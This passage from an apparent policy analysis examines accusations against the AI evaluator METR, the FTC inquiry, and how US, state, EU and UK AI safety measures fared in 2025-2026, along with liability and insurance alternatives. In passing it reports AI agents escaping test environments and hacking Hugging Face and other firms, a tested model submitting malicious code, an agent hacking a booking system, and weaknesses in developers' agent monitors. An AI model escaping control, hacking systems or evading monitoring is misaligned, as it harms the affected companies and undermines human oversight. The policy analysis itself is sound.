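The main accusation about money appeared on September 14 in a long post by the commentator Kevin Bass (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic stock into a foundation, Good Ventures, which funds much of the AI safety field. By Bass's figures, the stock's value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass argues that METR and the groups that support it would therefore suffer if Anthropic failed, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He also accuses the same donors of paying for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports reporters who cover AI. Three days later, the Washington Examiner made a related claim in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

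METR's account of its funding contradicts the payroll claim. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its published list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute but not Good Ventures, though the list is incomplete and gives no amounts. A weaker version of the charge is still valid, because METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. METR also uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates. The most useful number would be the share of METR's income that comes from people or foundations with a stake in a developer.

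Bass's larger theory is hard to disprove because no finding could count in METR's favour. Under this theory, if METR reports that a model is safe, it is protecting the stock, and if it reports a danger, it is feeding the fear that leads to regulation and more work for itself.

The personal ties are better documented. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the organisation that METR grew out of and later worked at the US AI Safety Institute. His career therefore connects an evaluator, the government's testing centre and a developer. An Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs another evaluator, Guidelight, and was previously an adviser at OpenAI and headed the AI programme at the grantmaker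 Longview Philanthropy. Alexander, who defends the safety movement, adds that Amodei brought Hedley to OpenAI.

METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but compares METR with financial auditors, whose rules would treat someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic by that standard. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can end its access at will, neither of which disclosure can fix.

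The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has written an independence standard for the field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in it. Its employment check misses people who recently left a developer, previously consulted for one or have a job offer pending. It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also does nothing about an evaluator who goes easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back.

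METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation ended. METR says that it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging the models. This last argument is reasonable, but in making it they also concede the problem. If only a few hundred people can do the work and most of them know one another, an evaluator will seldom be both experienced and socially distant from the industry.

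The ties are a good reason to suspect METR of leniency towards developers, but they do little to support the usual allegation from opponents of regulation, which is that it exaggerates the danger. METR's researchers have reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that both Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. That gives some reassurance about leniency, though readers can't tell what METR left out of its published work.

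The critics also want different things. Gyges and Bak-Coleman object that the evaluators are not independent enough to restrain the companies. Foundation for Freedom Online objects to the power evaluators would gain over the companies. It adds that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Someone's views on immigration don't affect whether a test is sound, but they may well affect whether a conservative senator believes the result. A stricter independence standard would answer Gyges and Bak-Coleman's objection but would probably make little difference to Foundation for Freedom Online.

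### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Another accusation, which goes beyond METR, is that developers talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to bring in rules that only large companies can satisfy.

Alexander replies that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before co-founding Anthropic. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in stock by leaving.

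That is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence about who would benefit from the resulting rules, because a sincere belief can also be profitable. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, accepts that the fear is real and even calls it almost religious. Petti objects that acting on it would keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the research it needs to understand the technology and defend itself.

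Petti's objection is harder for evaluators to answer, because it would hold even if every evaluator were honest. An embedded team needs time and staff from the company, which Anthropic can spare more easily than a start-up can. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would remove most of the problem. Amodei's proposal is already fairly close to such a rule, because it is addressed to frontier companies.

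### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 30, the day after the White House accord, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers. Reports differ on METR's position. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as one of the organisations under investigation. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR as well as from the companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). This difference matters because agencies routinely request documents from witnesses they don't suspect of anything. The ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC is enforcing, also applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so METR, a nonprofit, is more plausibly a witness than a defendant.

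In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

So far the FTC inquiry looks more like ordinary law enforcement than part of the attack on experts. The FTC opened it in the summer, before Coxon resigned and before METR became a target. The agency is asking two companies about incidents they disclosed themselves, and consumer agencies normally ask whether a company's safety promises deceived its customers. People who favour strict AI rules could welcome the inquiry. But companies may disclose fewer incidents if disclosure brings a subpoena.

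There are also reasons for caution. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and officials disclosed METR's involvement only two weeks after the administration's attacks on effective altruism. The content of any demand to METR would be the best guide to its purpose. Questions about what METR found at OpenAI would fit an inquiry into safety incidents, whereas questions about its donors, its staff's politics or its correspondence with journalists would resemble the demands that House Republicans made of disinformation researchers. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could bear the legal costs better than most evaluators.

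### What spread, and what changed

Of the six links that could make separate measures fail together, four were visible in 2026, and they did very different amounts of damage.

| Link | Where it appeared | Damage by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Political patron | One administration controls CAISSI's leadership, name and reporting line | Two directors gone, reports halted |
| Shared label | Critics grouped METR, Anthropic, donors and journalists under effective altruism | Hostile publicity, but no known loss of access |
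| Shared staff | Critics cited marriages, job moves and board seats | Doubts about METR's independence |
| Shared donors | Critics cited foundations that hold Anthropic stock | No known withdrawal of funds |
| Shared data | Not visible | None known |
| Legal trigger | Not visible, since most of the testing is voluntary | None known |

The attacks on effective altruism did not cause most of CAISSI's decline. The centre had lost both directors and stopped publishing by August, before the attacks peaked in September. The request to report to the White House came later, so the attacks might have contributed to it, but Trump was reorganising AI policy at the time and had just announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate it. The centre's troubles probably came from depending on a single patron. Most of the federal disinformation offices similarly closed within months of a change of government.

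Staff and donor ties gave critics their material, but there is no sign yet that they carried damage from one organisation to another.

METR's own position has improved since September. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate about the Hugging Face incident on the day the FTC confirmed its inquiry. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Between October 20 and November 5, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one test of OpenAI's monitoring. Some of this work must have begun before the attacks, so it is better evidence that METR kept its access than that anyone came to its defence. Anthropic had also promised the access in September, so withdrawing it under pressure would have been embarrassing.

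The attacks may have influenced Anthropic's choice of other evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Critics would struggle to portray Accenture as part of effective altruism. But Accenture is a business partner of Anthropic, so using it as an evaluator would replace a social conflict of interest with a commercial one.

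By early December, the campaign had changed what people said about private evaluators much more than it had changed the institutions. Three months is a short time to judge by, since for disinformation researchers about two years passed between the first lawsuit and the end of Stanford's election work. Anthropic is also the developer least likely to abandon METR. A better test will come when a company less sympathetic to outside evaluation decides whether to renew METR's access, because it could cite the accusations as a reason to refuse.

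## Which AI safety measures weakened and which held, 2025 to 2026

Leaving aside the federal testing centre, only one major AI safety measure disappeared in 2025 and 2026, and a new president ended it by signing an order. Several others lost provisions before becoming law or started late, and a few are getting stronger. Distrust of experts isn't the most likely cause of any of these changes.

### The repeal of President Biden's AI order

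In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal counts as a collapse because no new evidence about the risks prompted it, but it didn't follow a public loss of faith in AI testers. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

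An executive order is the easiest kind of measure to remove, because it rests on the president's authority alone and the next president can revoke it. But this order's definition of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, survived. State legislators had copied the threshold into bills that a president can't repeal, and most state bills on frontier AI still use it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

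### State laws and the federal attempts to override them

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not protect whistleblowers.

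California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each lost the provision that relied most on outside experts. California's legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act contained the same duty, but the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed did not. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an evaluator. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. The RAISE Act's sponsors say lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or dilute their bill (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Sponsors have reason to emphasize the opposition they faced, but CSIS also reports fierce opposition to the audit duty. Illinois has since passed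 SB 315, which includes that duty.

The federal government has tried several ways of overriding state AI laws. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules and dropped it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. A week later New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have required assessment by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. So even two legislators who wanted to suspend state laws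 were willing to rely more on outside experts than California or New York does.

None of these attempts had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each one since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so only Congress or the courts could. The task force is still a threat, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, expects any binding safety requirement in California to face federal opposition.

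New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state is only beginning to set up enforcement. Its AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Developers can now register with the state, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

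California's AI safety law did not cover this summer's hack by an OpenAI system, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom's administration responded on November 18 by recommending mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). In June, CSIS had found little support for shutdown rules, which were part of a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The incidents seem to have changed that within five months. But the administration's proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January.

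Support for the state laws extends beyond Democrats. In October, a month after the attacks on METR began, the conservative American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

### The EU's AI Act

On August 2, 2026, as scheduled, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

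The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns the incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in mid-October that the Commission was looking into them. By December 6 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the Commission's powers cover much less of what developers do before release than they appear to.

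The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, is also at work. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, took part in a November meeting where officials gave an update on enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, co-founded. A European politician who wanted to copy the American attacks on evaluators could easily use that connection.

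The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards.

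Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, before most of the Act applied. The experts largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than scope or technical detail in keeping AI rules useful. Hardly any worked in industry, where opinions may differ. If the experts are right, the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of the Act's strength than the delay is.

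### The British institute and international bodies

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A few days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in 2026. CSIS treats the new names of the institute and the summits as signs that safety had fallen out of favour in international policy.

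The institute's work has changed less than its name. It stopped researching bias, but it still tests frontier models and, unlike CAISSI, publishes results. It also survived an embarrassing accident in July, when a model it was testing with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute published an investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and on December 1 it reported new tests of two OpenAI models. Opponents could have used the accident to discredit AI testers in general, but no powerful British politician seems to have wanted to. This fits the evidence from vaccine scares that the damage from a scandal depends on who takes it up. The institute still has no legal powers, so a hostile minister could do to it what the US government did to CAISSI.

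The international bodies have continued with less American support. Government testing institutes formed a network in November 2024, and a year later they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published its second full edition in February 2026. The US government backed the first edition but not the second. Neither body could ever compel developers to act, so they have mainly lost influence in the country where most of the leading developers are.

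### Company safety frameworks

Developers weakened some of their promises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind, by contrast, extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down.

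Compliance was also patchy. The Midas Project, Johnston's campaign group, tracked how well companies kept the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In its tracker, which CSIS cites, Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers got a C or worse. An advocacy group may grade harshly, but it was judging the companies against their own commitments.

Yet the frameworks influenced at least one expensive decision. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. So OpenAI acted on its own experts' warnings in the same month that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

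OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff suggests how much a company's safety measures depend on its management. In a letter of October 29, twenty House Democrats asked why OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The company had reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, and they say they never shared confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time. The letter adds that OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most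 capable models.

California's SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to keep publishing a safety framework, though they can still weaken it.

### Rival explanations

| Measure | Legitimacy sources | Status in late 2026 | Likeliest cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Election, expertise | Repealed in January 2025 | Change of government |
| California's SB 53 | Law, companies' expertise | In force without compulsory audits; state proposes stronger rules | Industry lobbying, then AI incidents |
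| New York's RAISE Act | Law, companies' expertise | Takes effect in January 2027 without compulsory audits | Industry lobbying |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, outside expertise | Enacted with compulsory audits | No change yet |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, expertise | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Legal timetable, then AI incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, technical standards | Postponed | Unfinished standards, business pressure |
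| UK AISI | Expertise, ministers' support | Active, with a narrower remit | Ministers' priorities |
| Network of testing institutes | Expertise, governments' consent | Active under a new name | Change of US government |
| International AI Safety Report | Expertise, fair procedure | Published without US backing | Change of US government |
| Company safety frameworks | Expertise, the company's own decision | Some weaker promises, but still in use | Competition between developers |

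Industry lobbying best explains why the state laws lost provisions. The companies also objected to compulsory outside evaluation in Europe, arguing that the code of practice for general-purpose models went further than the AI Act. Lobbyists could have been exploiting distrust of the evaluators, but they made these arguments in 2025, before most politicians had heard of METR. Some legislators may also have sincerely thought that outside evaluation was too new to require by law. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, since Illinois kept its audits.

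Competition with China explains the pattern less well, because governments have used it to justify both looser and tighter rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration attacked "onerous regulation" but also called for more evaluation of models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered a government review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. On June 12 it also blocked non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models. In New York, alarm about the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably led legislators to extend a draft of the RAISE Act to some cheaper models, though they later removed the extension.

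Unfinished standards and complaints from European companies seem to have contributed more to the EU's delays than American trade pressure did. Trade pressure is a plausible cause, since Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. But the rules for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers, took effect on time, and the rules that the EU postponed also apply to a great many European businesses. Trade pressure could still influence whether the Commission opens its investigations and how large any fines are. It may also have contributed to the British institute's new name, since Britain wanted a trade deal with Washington, but the timing is the only evidence.

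A change of government explains the repeal of Biden's order and the American retreat from international work. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November may soon have the opposite effect. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, although the patchwork of state laws will probably continue.

There has also been a backlash against AI itself. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that as harms accumulated, the public would demand intervention and politicians who dismissed the concerns would lose credibility. California's new proposals and the EU's inquiries followed well-publicised incidents. Anger at the companies may therefore have protected safety measures from the campaign against evaluators, or outweighed that campaign.

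### Laws that depend on one source of expertise

US vaccine law gave a single committee's advice automatic legal force, so dismissing the committee affected many rules. No AI law in the table works quite like that. The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission can also act without an alert. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 mostly relies on the developers' own experts and lets government bodies verify what they report. Destroying METR's reputation would hardly affect developers' duties under SB 53.

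The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to the vaccine case, because the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write most of the technical detail. Delays at those bodies were enough to postpone the rules, without anyone having to discredit the bodies themselves.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside evaluation, but they may skip it if they can't find adequately qualified evaluators. A campaign that drove evaluators out of business, or persuaded officials that none were qualified, could therefore suspend the duty without anyone amending the code. Illinois's law needs evaluators that both developers and regulators accept, though it doesn't depend on any particular one.

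California could create a new single point of failure. The recent law SB 813 lets the state approve organisations to verify AI systems, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. If legislators follow Newsom's advice and make independent testing compulsory, the officials who approve the testers will become very powerful. A governor hostile to the law could then approve only lenient testers.

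SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill also all use the 10^26 computing threshold from Biden's order and the $500 million revenue test. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the threshold by May 2026. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use. If dangerous abilities appear in models trained with less computing, none of the three will cover them. The EU can designate a smaller model individually, which gives it some protection against this failure.

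The same people helped to write many of the rules. Bengio supported the California bill that Newsom vetoed, then led work on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the expert report that inspired SB 53. According to CSIS, some civil society groups involved in both places had the same donors. Contributors to *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on carrying out SB 53, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, Coefficient Giving and the state's emergency services office. Rob Reich, one of the four experts who advised on Newsom's latest proposals, was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Opponents could chart the connections around these laws, as they did with METR.

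So far, these overlaps in staff haven't spread damage from one measure to another. The US institute declined while the laws and codes that its former advisers and their colleagues worked on gained force. If shared staff alone strongly linked the measures, those laws and codes should have weakened too. But they also had more legal backing and different political patrons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared staff.

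### How much one period can show

A simple calculation shows roughly how severe a backlash these ten cases can rule out. If a backlash against experts reached all ten, and each independently had a 0.8 probability of collapsing, as in the worked example of a severe backlash, the chance that no more than one would collapse is about 4 in a million. If the probability of collapse was 0.5, that chance is about 1 percent. At 0.3 it is 15 percent, so a fairly mild backlash could easily have produced what happened.

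This comparison is weakest in assuming that the backlash reached all ten measures. The September campaign was American and focused on evaluators and effective altruism, so it may never have reached the British institute or the EU's standards. If it didn't, we can't tell from their survival how they would fare under attack. The ten measures also aren't separate tests, since New York's legislators borrowed from California's, and Illinois's law didn't exist in 2025.

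Estimating a correlation would take several periods with a backlash and several without. These two years had one change of US government and one campaign against evaluators, and the new administration and its allies ran that campaign. Even if all ten measures had collapsed, nobody could have said with confidence which of the two was responsible. Comparisons between countries and states help a little, because the patrons differ while the period stays the same, and they suggest that patrons were the more important cause.

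California's and New York's legislatures had also finished their regular sessions before the attacks began in September, so they will not have a normal opportunity to weaken SB 53 or the RAISE Act in response until January.

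## Alternatives backed by law, liability and insurance

In 2025 and 2026, AI safety measures weakened mostly because governments changed or companies lobbied. Measures that no single politician controls should be more likely to survive. Courts, insurers and private verification firms can all pressure AI developers, and their authority comes at least partly from law or money rather than expertise.

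Liability and insurance depend less on the developer accepting expert authority. A company that thinks AI testers are fools may still take precautions out of self-interest, to avoid a lawsuit or a higher premium. But a court or an insurer has to find out how dangerous the model was, and it may have to ask the same testers.

### Liability for harm

Liability lets a victim sue whoever caused a harm and recover money by showing that the defendant caused it. Under negligence law, the victim must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability even a careful defendant pays. Other companies see the award and take more care, until a further precaution would cost more than the damages it is likely to save.

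Anaesthesia is a good example of liability improving safety. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society began to study insurers' files on past claims to learn what had gone wrong, and in 1986 it adopted national standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Twenty years later, their insurance cost less after inflation than it had before. Better monitoring equipment arrived in the same years, so the lawsuits don't explain all of the improvement, and they worked partly because experts studied the claims.

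Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product, so Garcia could use product-liability law. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

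Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) complain in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that most lawsuits end this way, in lawyer-drafted settlements instead of expert investigations of what went wrong. They work for an AI insurer and are proposing an alternative, but the Garcia case fits their description.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law. Victims would have to prove negligence, which is hard when few norms exist for what a careful developer does. Several proposals would make such cases easier to win. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On a natural reading, a company hacked by a runaway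 AI agent would have to prove what the agent did, but not that its developer had been careless. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would go further by making frontier developers strictly liable, barring them from forcing victims into private arbitration, and giving victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

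Politicians can't dismiss the victims who bring lawsuits, but they can change what the law lets them sue for. After several American cities sued gun makers, Congress in 2005 shielded the industry from most lawsuits over crimes committed with its products. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed a conditional shield for AI developers who disclose how they train their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reports. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive the same year, although this year's incidents have revived calls for one, which are the subject of Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

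Congress would at least have to hold a public vote to shield developers from liability, whereas the federal AI testing centre stopped publishing its reports without any vote.

### Why some opponents of regulation prefer lawsuits

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The same argument featured in the September campaign against AI safety advocates. So at least some of the people attacking the evaluators are publicly committed to letting victims sue.

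A lawsuit needs no new agency, which appeals to an administration whose economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, has ruled out "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (quoted in *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, The Star, 2026). A lawsuit also concerns a harm that has already happened, so nobody has to believe a forecast. The general law treats an AI developer like any other business. Lyons (2025) warns in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special liability rules for AI would deter people from using it and favour rich companies over start-ups.

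A less flattering explanation is that existing law may seldom make a developer pay. Legal experts told Eastland that the law may be too weak to deal with AI agents and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user is responsible. Axios describes an Australian case in which an agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class, and another customer lost their place. The blame could fall on the user, the model's developer or a company in between.

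Support for bills that would close these gaps is a fair test of people who praise liability, and some Republicans pass it. Josh Hawley sponsored the AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill, with the Democrat Dick Durbin, and Celeste Maloy is one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors. In September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of AI that causes harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Lyons, by contrast, opposes liability rules written for AI. The coalition for liability is therefore broad, but its members disagree about how easy it should be for a victim to win.

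Liability also has the support of plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually take a share of what they win and so don't depend on the philanthropists who fund evaluators. The campaign for stricter liability has closer ties to those philanthropists. Jaan Tallinn, whose donations critics hold against METR, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Critics could attach the effective altruism label much more easily to the institute's model bill than to centuries of negligence law.

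### Insurance

An insurer that covers a developer's liability promises to pay for the harms the developer causes, so it estimates the risk, sets a price, and may insist on precautions. It keeps monitoring the developer while the policy runs, and can raise the price or refuse to renew. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that the law require frontier developers to buy such insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not need to judge which models were safe.

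One of two American precedents for the idea is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded under another name in 1894. Fire insurers backed it because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that might burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil argues that this still works because a faulty product would hurt the customers themselves. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it, so its customers would demand less safety.

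Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings but has no legal powers. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, and just three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers then redesigned their cars to do better. Insurers can check the institute's ratings against their own claims because Americans crash millions of cars a year. No AI evaluator has this advantage, because insurers would have no claims from AI catastrophes to check its ratings against.

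Insurers already cover some AI risks. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI. But some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, as Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, and specialists and start-ups are trying to fill the gap. An exclusion is a warning that the insurer can't price the risk, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to make the developer safer.

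Weil expects competition to keep premiums accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. That works for frequent harms, but claims for rare ones may not arrive for decades. Until then, the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the lowest premium and win the customers.

Insurers are also vulnerable to political attack. In 2021 several of the world's largest formed the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which committed them to reducing the emissions associated with their policies. In May 2023 a group of Republican state attorneys general suggested that the alliance might break antitrust law. Many members left within weeks, and it closed in 2024. Insurers that agreed on common safety conditions for AI developers could face the same accusation. An insurer acting alone would be harder to attack. A company may also keep following experts whom the government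 has rejected, as American health insurers did with childhood vaccines.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under a third approach, the state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to check whether developers achieve them. Developers choose and pay a firm, and receive some benefit if it certifies them. Supporters call these firms independent verification organisations and argue that specialists competing for business can keep their standards more up to date than a legislature can.

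Connecticut's version is a pilot programme that allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers and requires an evaluation (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot starts in July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI, and a certificate will help a company in court without giving it full immunity. California's legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up its introduction, according to Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that sponsored the law. Weil had criticised the bill in July because it would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, giving them a reason to do only what the certificate required.

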